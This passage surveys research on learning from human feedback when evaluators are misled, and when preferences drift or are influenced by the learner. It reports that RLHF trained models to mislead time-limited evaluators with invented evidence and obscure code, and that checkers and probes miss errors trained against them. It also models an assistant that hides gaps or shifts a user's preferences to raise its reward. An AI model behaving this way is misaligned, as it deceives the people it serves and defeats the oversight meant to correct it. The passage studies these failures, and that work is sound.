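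Even with such a correction, the learner may still be unable to determine the true values. Suppose it knows that the reader gives a plain report an 80% chance of being sound, and it infers an apparent value of 8. This fits true values of 10 for a sound report and 0 for one with a hidden gap. It also fits 5 and 20, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. Under the second pair, the assistant should hide gaps whenever it can. The appendix doesn't show which pair is right, because the reader might add 4 points for an appendix instead of subtracting 1. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the true values that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's possible beliefs, provided that some reward function could produce the change. Comparisons leave further ambiguity even when the evaluator sees everything.

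Feedback on a few reports whose sources the reader has checked herself would remove the ambiguity here. She values a checked, sound report at 10, so the learner can solve 8 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × v for v, the value of a report with a hidden gap, and gets 0. Lang and Forré generalise this condition. They assume that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of the strengths of certain features, such as soundness or length. Her feedback then determines the value of every possible outcome if each outcome's true features can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of the features she expects in the items she judges. They call a belief model with no remaining ambiguity *complete*.

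The learner must also get her beliefs roughly right. If it assumes that her trust in plain reports is 75%, it solves 8 = 7.5 + 0.25v and puts the value of a hidden gap at 2, which is wrong but harmless. If it assumes 60%, it gets 5 and prefers hiding a gap to admitting one. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values, but how small the belief errors must be depends on the case. For a reader whose trust is really 98%, a plain report looks worth 9.8, and assuming 96% gives the same estimate of 5. The correction is therefore most sensitive to errors about the most trusting evaluators, who are also the easiest to mislead.

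Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which standard training did not choose the best policy. When they gave the learner the correct belief model, it found the best policy in three of them. Ambiguity about the reward explains the failure in the fourth, and they attribute one of the successes to luck because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also construct a case in which a reward that fits the feedback under the correct belief model leads to worse behaviour than standard training does.

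Lang and Forré switched to features because nobody can write down a real evaluator's beliefs about every possible course of events. They also stop requiring an exact model. A model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If it is also complete, the learner can use it as a substitute. They propose building such models from foundation models, large networks trained on broad data. Research on sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding readable features inside networks) suggests that the internal features of such a network might translate linearly into the concepts that people use. They offer this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiment. It would also require accurately predicting what a person believes on seeing a particular output, including outputs that training has made misleading.

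Later work also considers other beliefs, such as what evaluators believe about the system's abilities, the subject of *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Someone may prefer a risky shortcut because she expects the trained system to handle it perfectly, and the result can be catastrophic if it doesn't. A study with human participants confirmed that such beliefs affect preferences. The paper recommends that evaluators judge by the best policy that training could produce. *RLHS* (2025) addresses users' mispredictions of how an answer will affect them once they act on it. It proposes simulating the later consequences and collecting feedback in hindsight. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how errors in a model of the environment distort beliefs about the environment's hidden state, which in turn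 distort the learned reward.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human evaluators who had access to everything they needed but too little time to use it.

For one task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and compared outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling the evaluators which was which. They determined the correct answers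 using people without a time limit for the passages and full sets of tests for the programs.

The researchers trained the question-answering model on two rewards. One came from a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The programming task had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

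| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540), so they had not become lazier. The training method itself worked, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

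The trained models produced more persuasive evidence for wrong answers, some of it invented, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's first test and the earlier model's failed it, although the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier model's passed 58.3%.

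The models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, are small and now several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current systems, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often people misjudge those. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for o1, a more capable model from 2024, which reports that o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information. The documentation doesn't measure how this affected evaluators. But the mechanism requires only that evaluators make mistakes that training can exploit, whatever the size of the model.

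### Information without a reliable training signal

The reader could check a source if she had an hour to spare. Other facts may be impossible for anyone to check, such as whether the assistant noticed a counterexample and gave it too little weight. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such facts *inaccessible information*. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda that builds on his idea, describes them as information that an intelligent system may learn even though nobody can construct a gold-standard training signal for it, meaning a signal accurate enough to treat as the truth.

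The agenda's main example is language. Children learn to tell correct usage from error even though everyone makes mistakes in speech, teachers sometimes correct the wrong thing, and linguists still cannot state all the rules of grammar. The agenda concludes that a learner should treat every piece of feedback as evidence that it may later reinterpret. For example, it might discover that someone's judgements are worse just before lunch. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs is another way to reinterpret feedback. But if the learner also learns how to interpret the feedback, developers no longer have a fixed measure of error to train it against, which the agenda acknowledges is a serious challenge.

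A system may well have the missing information, in which case developers could try to train it to answer questions honestly. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyzes training that rewards answers matching the evaluator's best guess. It proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system trained this way reports what the evaluator would believe. For example, if the reader accepts citations that merely look right, an assistant that truthfully reports a bad citation loses reward whenever she would have accepted it. A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce either an honest system or one that imitates the evaluator, because the two behave identically on the training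 data. Neither theorem rules out methods that use a signal other than the evaluator's best guess.

### Giving the evaluator an AI assistant

The most popular remedy is to help evaluators see more. Researchers working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, have tried using AI systems to criticise an output, write tests for it, break the task into smaller pieces, or debate each other in front of a judge.

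Suppose such help is a checker that never raises a false alarm and catches a share d of hidden gaps. When it catches one, the reader gives the report its true value of 0. When it finds nothing, her belief that the report is sound rises, by Bayes' rule, from 0.8 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − d)). With d = 0.5 that is about 0.89, so she values a report with a hidden gap at 8.9 half the time and at 0 otherwise. The average of 4.4 is still higher than the 4 points for admitting the gap. Hiding the gap scores lower than admitting it once the checker catches more than 5/9 of hidden gaps (about 56%). With these numbers, the appendices stop being worth adding at the same point, because the reader then values a plain report that passes the check at more than 9.

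The calculation assumes that d stays the same during training. But training a policy against the checker rewards errors that the checker misses, so a detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be far too high for the errors that remain. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. In an earlier study, a probe scored 99.3% (where 50% is chance) at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' improved version did little better than guessing on the errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. They also note that most experiments on assisted evaluation have not included subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

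Assistance also helps only if the judge uses it well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that a judge may favour whatever supports her existing opinion, and notes that scalable oversight research has rarely studied such effects, although they are well known from research on how people use computers. A judge who already believes a claim may welcome a weak argument for it and dismiss a good objection, so the assistance would make her more confident but no more accurate.

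*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a frontier AI company using these protocols in production. It also reports finding no literature on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research. The evidence so far supports using assistance to catch more errors, but doesn't yet show that assisted evaluators can withstand a policy trained against them.

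### How the loss grows with imperfect feedback

Developers may hope that several evaluators will make up for one another's blind spots. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how far this can work. In each of K rounds, a learner produces an output, and M sources compare it with the output of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's output with probability p*, while source m prefers it with probability p_m. The *deviation budget* ω limits how far any one source may stray over the whole period:

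Σ |p_m − p*| ≤ ω, summed over all K rounds

A source whose probabilities are off by 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds uses up a budget of 100. Random disagreement doesn't count, since a source that chose with the ideal probabilities would have zero deviation.

Regret here is the total shortfall, over all rounds, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's output to the reference. When the learner already knows how its actions lead to outcomes, Shi and colleagues' algorithm keeps regret to the order of

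√(K/M) + ω

leaving out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward. The first term comes from random noise and shrinks with more sources. With 10,000 rounds it is 50 for 4 sources and 10 for 100 sources. The second term stays at 100 in both cases. Extra sources therefore stop helping much once ω exceeds √(K/M). If the learner must also discover how its actions lead to outcomes, it pays a further cost that more evaluators cannot reduce, because they all judge the same events.

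No algorithm can avoid the second term in the worst case. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one kind of report to the reference 51% of the time and another kind 50% of the time, while every source prefers either kind 50% of the time. The sources differ from the ideal judge by at most 0.01 per round, which keeps them within a budget of 100 over 10,000 rounds, but their answers contain no information about which kind is better. The learner can only guess, so it picks the worse kind in about half of the rounds and loses 0.01 each time, for a total regret of about 50.

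Treating imperfect feedback as merely noisy can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all the answers and allows only for random error has regret of the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With ω = 100 and K = 10,000, as before, ω√K is 10,000, which is the maximum. Such an algorithm assigns high confidence to a biased estimate and keeps acting on it. Their own algorithm stops the bias from multiplying by giving less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about. It needs an upper limit on ω to set these weights, and if that limit is too low, its guarantee no longer holds.

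A permanent blind spot uses up the budget quickly. Suppose the reference policy discloses gaps and the learner's policy hides them. An ideal judge would prefer the report that hides a gap with probability σ(0 − 4) ≈ 0.02, but the trusting reader prefers it with probability σ(8 − 4) ≈ 0.98. Gaps occur in 30% of reports, so over 10,000 rounds her total deviation from the ideal judge is about 3,000 × 0.96 ≈ 2,900. A hundred equally trusting readers would each deviate by the same amount, and doubling the number of rounds would double it.

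## Preferences that change for reasons outside the agent's control

Even if a reader can check every source, her old judgements may mislead a learner. For example, a reward model fitted to all her past answers may keep recommending thorough reports after a new job leaves her little time to read them.

To track preferences that change for reasons outside a person's control, the learner has to give her older judgements less weight, which leaves it with fewer judgements to average out her errors. The right balance depends on how fast preferences change and how much of the variation in people's answers is only inconsistency.

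### How much judgements move

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life that a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

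On the repeated questions, people gave a different answer from their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

These figures don't yet show that anyone's preference changed, because a person with fixed scores who follows the Bradley-Terry formula also varies her answers. She departs from her usual answer 6% of the time when the two scores differ by about 2.75, and 20% of the time when they differ by about 1.39. The formula also predicts that people will be less consistent when the options are close, as they were here.

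To distinguish a change of view from inconsistency, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then had the models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. *Model stability* is the extent to which the predictions from different sessions agree beyond chance. Someone who weighs the facts the same way each time but sometimes makes mistakes should have unstable answers but fairly stable models. Both should be unstable if the person starts to care less about criminal records.

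The separation is imperfect. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person would disagree somewhat even if her preferences had not changed, and more so if she often slips. The two kinds of stability were strongly correlated (0.65). Models also agreed less the further apart their sessions were, which is better evidence of drift because random slips alone would not produce that pattern. That correlation was only −0.12, so drift over one or two weeks seems to be real but small compared with inconsistency.

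Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of both measures, which gave 147 who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 in between. A neural network with Bradley-Terry scores, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points, though its error rate was higher than the neural network's in every group. Noise would produce such differences even without drift. But noise alone would not make errors grow with the number of questions since training, as they did in the least stable group for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

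Fewer studies have asked people to judge the same AI outputs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, a person whose preference is fixed but who picks the response she prefers only 80% of the time would also agree with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Because "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where someone had called one response much better.

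*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar check, in which annotators repeated their ratings of how alike two AI responses were after a long delay. On a five-point scale, they exactly reproduced 16 of 24 ratings of overall similarity and 19 of 24 ratings of similarity of meaning. Similarity ratings are not preferences, but even they changed a fifth to a third of the time.

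None of these data cover more than about two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Developers may use a preference dataset for much longer than two weeks. Lambert sees unstable preferences as a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

### Noise against lag

Suppose that after each report, the reader gives a number for how much detail she wants. Each answer differs from her current preference by a random error of typical size s. Her preference moves by d between answers, always in the same direction. The assistant estimates her current preference by averaging her last w answers, a method called a sliding window.

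Averaging shrinks the random error to s/√w. But the answers are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind her by about dw/2. Together the error is roughly

s/√w + dw/2

A wider window lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where one more answer would reduce the noise by exactly as much as it adds to the lag:

s / (2w^(3/2)) = d/2, which gives w = (s/d)^(2/3)

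With s = 1 and d = 0.001, the best window is 100 answers, and the error is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A window of 10 gives an error of about 0.32, nearly all of it noise. A window of 1,000 gives about 0.53, nearly all of it lag. If the preference were fixed, 1,000 answers would bring the error down to 0.03.

At the best window, the error is 1.5 · (s²d)^(1/3), so extra questions reduce it less than they would if her preference were fixed. If the assistant asks twice as often, her preference moves half as far between answers, and the smallest possible error falls by 21%, compared with 29% for a fixed preference. To halve the error, the assistant has to ask eight times as often, compared with four times as often for a fixed preference.

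Comparisons give less information than numerical ratings. When two reports have nearly equal scores, one choice between them measures the gap about as well as a rating with noise of standard deviation s = 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With the same drift, the best window grows to about 159 answers and the error to 0.24.

A learner can also reduce the weight of old answers gradually, rather than dropping them once they leave a window. *Discounting* multiplies the weight of every past answer by a number ρ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. Under steady drift the two methods perform nearly the same. With ρ = 0.98 the average age of the evidence is 49 answers and the random error is 0.10 · s, almost exactly as with a window of 100. They differ after a sudden change. Fifty answers later, half of a 100-answer window still dates from before the change, but only 36% of the discounted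 weight does. After 100 answers the window contains nothing from before the change, whereas those older answers still carry 13% of the discounted weight.

### Detecting a change, or modelling it

Windows and discounts throw away useful evidence when a preference stays the same for a long time. A learner could instead keep all its data until there is evidence that the preference has changed, and then start again.

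A simple way to detect a change in preference is to keep a counter. Suppose the reader has been choosing thorough reports 80% of the time. The counter goes up by one whenever she chooses a short report and down by one whenever she chooses a thorough one, but never below zero. When it reaches 4, the assistant concludes that her preference has changed and discards her earlier choices. If she switches to choosing short reports 80% of the time, the counter reaches 4 after about 6 choices on average. If her preference hasn't changed, her occasional slips cause a false alarm about once in 560 choices.

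Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the average delay to about 3 choices, but false alarms then come every 30 choices. Small changes are much harder to catch. If her share of thorough reports falls only from 80% to 70%, the original counter needs about 115 choices to sound the alarm. Slow, steady drift is even harder for this kind of detector to catch, because the old answers never suddenly stop fitting.

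Another approach is to describe the change itself. The *dynamic Bradley-Terry model* gives every score a date:

P(A preferred to B | x, t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

Statisticians have used such models to track sports teams whose strength changes over a season. Estimating a separate score for every date would leave almost no data for each, so the learner needs both the formula and an assumption about how scores at different dates are related.

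If the reader's taste for detail moves in a straight line, for example, the assistant can fit a line to her answers and use its latest point as the estimate. This removes the lag but doubles the random error, to about 2s/√w. A window of 1,000 answers gives an error of 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the best average. The improvement comes entirely from assuming a straight line, so if her taste reversed halfway, the fitted line would continue in the old direction.

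A learner can also look for patterns of change in other people's data, as Sun and colleagues hope to do with their transformer.

### Discounting old comparisons in a language model

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. DPO takes the formula for the best policy, with π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ), and solves it for the reward:

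r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

Any policy therefore implies a set of scores. An output scores highly if the policy has made it more likely than it was at the start. In a comparison between two outputs for the same request the last term cancels, so the implied gap between the chosen output w and the rejected output l is

h = λ log(π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − λ log(π(l | x) / π₀(l | x))

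If the assistant initially wrote each kind of report half the time and now writes thorough ones 73% of the time, then with λ = 1 the implied gap is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. DPO fits these gaps to the recorded choices by adjusting the policy to minimise the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons.

Son and colleagues' version, Non-Stationary DPO, adds one factor. A comparison from time tᵢ counts less the further it lies before the present time T:

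Loss = −Σᵢ ρ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log σ(hᵢ)

The method is designed for data that follow a dynamic Bradley-Terry model, but it fits only the present scores, not the past ones.

Suppose the reader chose thorough reports 80% of the time for ten months and 20% of the time in the two months since she changed jobs, with equally many comparisons each month. Thorough reports win 70% of all comparisons, so standard DPO fits a gap of 0.85 in their favour. With ρ = 0.6 per month, the weighted share falls to about 42%, which reverses the recommendation, but the fitted gap is only −0.34, while the true gap is now −1.39. With ρ = 0.3, the fitted gap is closer, at −1.08, but the weights add up to only 1.4 months of answers, so her mistaken answers affect the fit more.

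Their guarantee doesn't require the preference to follow any particular path. It uses a *variation budget* B, a limit on the total distance that the best policy's parameters θ travel over the whole period:

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B

The preference may spend this budget in one jump or in many small steps. Son and colleagues split the estimation error into a learning part, due to limited and noisy data, and a tracking part, due to movement. These correspond to the noise and the lag of the sliding window. For a policy based on m fixed features, they set ρ = 1 − √(B/(mT)) and prove that the expected loss in reward is at most of the order of

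m · √B / n^(1/4)

leaving out logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. They compare this with methods for fixed rewards, whose error shrinks like 1/√n. If B stays the same, halving the new bound takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. If the preference keeps drifting at a steady pace, B grows along with the data, and the bound doesn't shrink however long the developers go on collecting.

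The theorem also requires some data from every period and a known value of B. In practice, nobody can determine B directly from a set of comparisons.

Son and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulation with 8 features and 100 time steps. The preference stayed fixed for the first third of the time steps, shifted during the second, and stayed at its new position for the rest. Any ρ between 0.5 and 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy on new comparisons. In this simulation B is about 3.1, so the formula would have given a ρ of about 0.94, which is within that range. Sliding windows did equally well at the best width, but wider windows that reached back into the period of change did worse. Standard DPO, which weights all comparisons equally, was the least accurate.

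They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, on three kinds of data with artificial drift:

| Source of the changing labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey answers on global issues, moving gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Non-Stationary DPO above 60% accuracy; methods that ignore time around 55% |
| One automatic reward model before a certain date and another one after it | advantages of up to about 20 points when the change came late and affected most labels |
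| Scores for helpfulness giving way gradually to scores for safety | an advantage of more than 10 points |

When the preference didn't change, or the change affected no more than about 70% of the labels, discounting did as well as standard DPO. Son and colleagues conclude that developers lose nothing by using discounting when they are unsure whether preferences have drifted. They also tried adding the date to each request so that the language model could learn how preferences varied over time, but this didn't meaningfully improve results on the survey data.

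No person changed her mind in any of these experiments. The sudden changes also suit discounting, because the newest labels all come from one fixed source. For the helpfulness and safety data with a sudden change, Son and colleagues calculated ρ from the date of the change. Their rule gives 0.91 for a change at step 50 of 100 and 0.77 for a change at step 80. A developer who knew that date could delete the older data instead.

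### What a moving target costs

A policy like this stays fixed after training while its users' preferences keep changing. An assistant that keeps learning can still miss a change, because the reader rates only the reports she receives. Suppose it sends her only thorough reports, and she comes to prefer short ones while liking thorough ones as much as before. Her ratings stay the same, so the assistant can't detect the change unless it occasionally sends her a short report.

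Researchers call this kind of problem a *bandit*, after the slot machine. In every round, the learner picks one option and sees only that option's reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with an ideal learner that always picks the best current option. With fixed rewards, regret over T rounds can grow as slowly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

With moving rewards, the sliding window already indicates the answer. Let V be the variation budget, here the total amount by which the rewards may change. If the change is even, it amounts to d = V/T per round, and the best window leaves an error proportional to d^(1/3) in each round. Over T rounds this adds up to something proportional to

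T · (V/T)^(1/3) = V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proved in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, and gave an algorithm that achieves it. With V = 10 and T = 10,000, the rate equals 1,000, compared with √T = 100 for fixed rewards.

If preferences instead jump S times and stay fixed in between, the learner can in effect solve S separate problems of length T/S. Its regret is about √(T/S) on each problem, or √(ST) in total. With ten jumps in 10,000 rounds, the total is about 316, well below the worst case for a variation budget of 10.

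Aadirupa Saha and Shubham Gupta showed in 2022 that regret grows with V, S and T at the same rates in a *duelling bandit*, where the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. The simplest algorithms need V or S in advance to choose their window, but Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo showed in 2021 that, for ordinary bandits and several related problems, a learner can reach the best rates without knowing either. These results limit the total loss but don't identify when a particular person has changed, and all of them still allow losses to continue if the preference never stops changing.

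A variation budget limits how far the target itself moves, unlike Shi and colleagues' deviation budget, which limits how far evaluators stray from it.

### Why one rate of exploration does not suit everyone

A learner that stops updating fares worst. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, consider what happens when a fraction f of users reverse their preferences at time T₀, so that the option each of them liked best becomes the one they like least. If the learner keeps using its old scores, its expected regret by time T is at least

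f · (T − T₀) · Δ

where Δ is the average difference in reward between the old favourite and the new one. If half of the users reverse and Δ is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the learner loses at least 2,000 over the next 10,000 interactions and 4,000 over the next 20,000. The loss grows in a straight line for as long as the model stays frozen.

Updating isn't enough if the assistant never tries anything new, but constant trials are wasteful when nothing has changed. Suppose the assistant sends the other kind of report in a fixed share e of cases, and a single trial reveals any change. If the reader changes her mind once every L reports, the assistant sends about eL unwanted reports as trials between changes, plus about 1/e before it discovers each change. The total, eL + 1/e, is smallest when e = 1/√L.

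If a reader's preference changes once every 10,000 reports, the best rate is 1%, and about 200 of those reports go wrong. At a rate of 10%, about 1,010 would go wrong. If the preference changes every 100 reports, the best rate is 10%, and about 20 of those reports go wrong. A rate of 1% would be too slow for this second reader, because noticing a change would take 100 reports on average, and by then her preference would have changed again.

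Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy state a general version of this tradeoff for learners that add a fixed bonus for uncertainty to each option's score. They claim that any such bonus reduces reward by a constant amount per round when users are stable, but that a learner without one recovers slowly after preferences reverse. Their proof doesn't establish the constant loss, because it gives only an upper bound. In an ordinary bandit, uncertainty also shrinks as evidence accumulates, and the loss from the bonus shrinks with it. But by then the learner has nearly stopped exploring, so it will be slow to notice a late change.

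### Forgetting only what has gone out of date

Their own method, PEARL, ties exploration to recent mistakes. For each user it keeps a running average ε of how far its predictions have been from her ratings:

new ε = 0.3 · old ε + 0.7 · latest error

It then picks the option with the highest value of

predicted rating + c · ε · uncertainty

where c is a constant. When predictions are good, ε is small and the learner simply picks what it expects her to like. When they go wrong, it starts trying options that it knows less about.

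A user's preferences rarely all change at once. The reader with the new job wants shorter reports but still cares just as much about accuracy. A sliding window or a discount on old data would weaken the evidence about both. PEARL records how much evidence it has in each direction of a 128-dimensional feature space. When a prediction error exceeds the user's running average, PEARL restores uncertainty only in the direction of the output that produced the error. The restored amount grows with the square of the error, and a cap keeps the learner from becoming less certain than it was before it had any data. If a change affects 5 of the 128 directions, raising uncertainty in all of them would add about 25 times as much uncertainty for the same effect, assuming the learner was about equally certain in every direction.

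Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe the delay in detecting a change as a single interaction, which is true only in the sense that one bad prediction moves ε most of the way to its new level. If ε is 0.1 and the reader gives 0.2 to a report with a predicted rating of 0.8, ε jumps to 0.45. It would jump by the same amount if she had clicked the wrong number. A false alarm does little harm here, since one normal rating with an error of 0.1 brings ε back down to about 0.2. But the method can't distinguish a slip from a change any sooner than another detector could.

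They tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. The learner chose one of four responses and saw only that response's rating. To simulate drift, they inverted some users' ratings after the initial training. The table gives the average rating after ten passes through the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always picking the best response would have scored 0.875.

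| Share of users reversed | PEARL | Updates but never explores | Never updates | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When preferences were reversed for three quarters of the users, the frozen model did worse than picking at random. Updating the model brought the largest improvement, and PEARL's exploration and selective forgetting added 2 to 5 points when users had changed. With stable users, these two features lowered performance by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

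Other ways of forgetting did worse than PEARL's in the test with half of the users reversed. Mild discounting scored 0.614, stronger discounting scored 0.581, and a learner that erased its confidence whenever average errors grew too large scored 0.621. The best sliding window scored 0.560, but it held the last 1,000 interactions across all users, less than one per user, so its score is weak evidence of how a separate window for each user would perform. PEARL retrains its predictions on at most the 2,000 most recent observations and selectively forgets only its confidence, which determines where it explores.

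The experiment doesn't really test the case that motivates the method. Reversing all of a user's ratings reverses everything she likes, including accuracy, so the change was partial only in that some users did not change. Each user also had about three interactions, which the learner went through ten times. After the first pass, which is the closest to real use, PEARL trailed the learner that never explored by 1.3 points with a quarter of the users reversed, had no significant advantage with half reversed, and led by 4.7 points with three quarters reversed.

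Selective forgetting accounted for 2.5 points of PEARL's final lead in a test where half of the users had their preferences reversed. In a test where preferences shifted over three passes and then settled, it accounted for only 0.2 points, and most of the lead came from exploring more after errors. A method that restored uncertainty after every interaction, rather than only after a surprise, scored 0.637 in the first test, almost as much as PEARL's 0.641.

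### What each method needs to know

All of these methods need to know the order in which people gave their judgements. Beyond that, each depends on some knowledge or assumption about the drift:

| Method | What the developers have to know or assume | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | the ratio of noise to drift, or how long the present preference has lasted | the pace of change varies |
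| Discounting | the same, expressed as one rate; for Non-Stationary DPO's guarantee, the variation budget | old judgements are still valid, or a change is very recent |
| Change detection | how large a change matters, and how many false alarms are acceptable | the preference drifts slowly |
| Scores that follow a set pattern | the form of the change, such as a straight line | the pattern breaks |
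| PEARL | that surprising ratings signal a change, and that the change affects few features | ratings are noisy, or everything changes at once |

Developers can estimate noise and drift by repeating questions. Two answers the reader gives within the same hour differ almost only by noise, typically by s√2. Answers k steps apart also differ by drift, which raises the typical difference to √(2s² + d²k²). With s = 1 and d = 0.001, that is 1.41 for an immediate repeat and 1.73 after 1,000 steps. Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeat, but their measure of response stability pools them. Each repeat takes the place of a question that could have covered something new.

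Repeating a question doesn't reveal why an answer changed, and how a method should handle the change depends on the reason. Many participants in the kidney study, including those with the steadiest answers, relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues see two explanations. Practice may have helped people work out what they cared about, in which case their latest answers are the best guide. Or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case a method that favours recent data gives the most weight to the worst answers.

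Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Their data suggest some caution about the replies. Participants scored how much each fact had influenced them, and these scores matched their choices least well among the people whose answers were most stable. These people used only a few of the facts but reported relying on more.

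## When the learner can influence the preference it is learning

The tracking methods described so far follow every lasting change in a reader's choices. If the assistant caused the change, following it can reward the assistant for causing it.

Suppose the reader values each thorough report at 6 and each short one at 2. After 50 short reports in a row, she would lose patience with long ones. She would then value each short report at 9, because short reports are easier for the assistant to get right. The assistant plans 200 reports ahead and scores each one by her preference at the time. Thorough reports throughout would score 200 × 6 = 1,200, while short reports throughout would score 50 × 2 + 150 × 9 = 1,450. The assistant therefore scores higher by changing her preference, although the short reports are worth only 200 × 2 = 400 by her original preference.

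A more accurate tracking method wouldn't help, because she really does prefer short reports by the end. Noticing the change sooner would only make the assistant's plan succeed sooner. The plan works only because the assistant both updates its target and plans over many future reports. If its scores were frozen, it would count every short report as 2 forever. If it had only 100 reports left to write, it wouldn't try to change her taste, since doing so would give a total score of 550 instead of 600.

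The assistant can also influence what it learns while her preference stays the same. If it asks for her opinion only on busy days, her answers will favour short reports.

### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while they act on it. A system takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The complete record is a history h, and a reward function R gives each complete history a number. A learning process ρ assigns each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). This definition is broad enough to include both asking a person and having the system write down a reward function of its own choice and adopt it.

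The system chooses the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

Here ξ is the system's prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it acts. The policy affects which history occurs, and the history determines which reward function is used for scoring. A policy can therefore gain value by leading to a reward function that gives higher scores.

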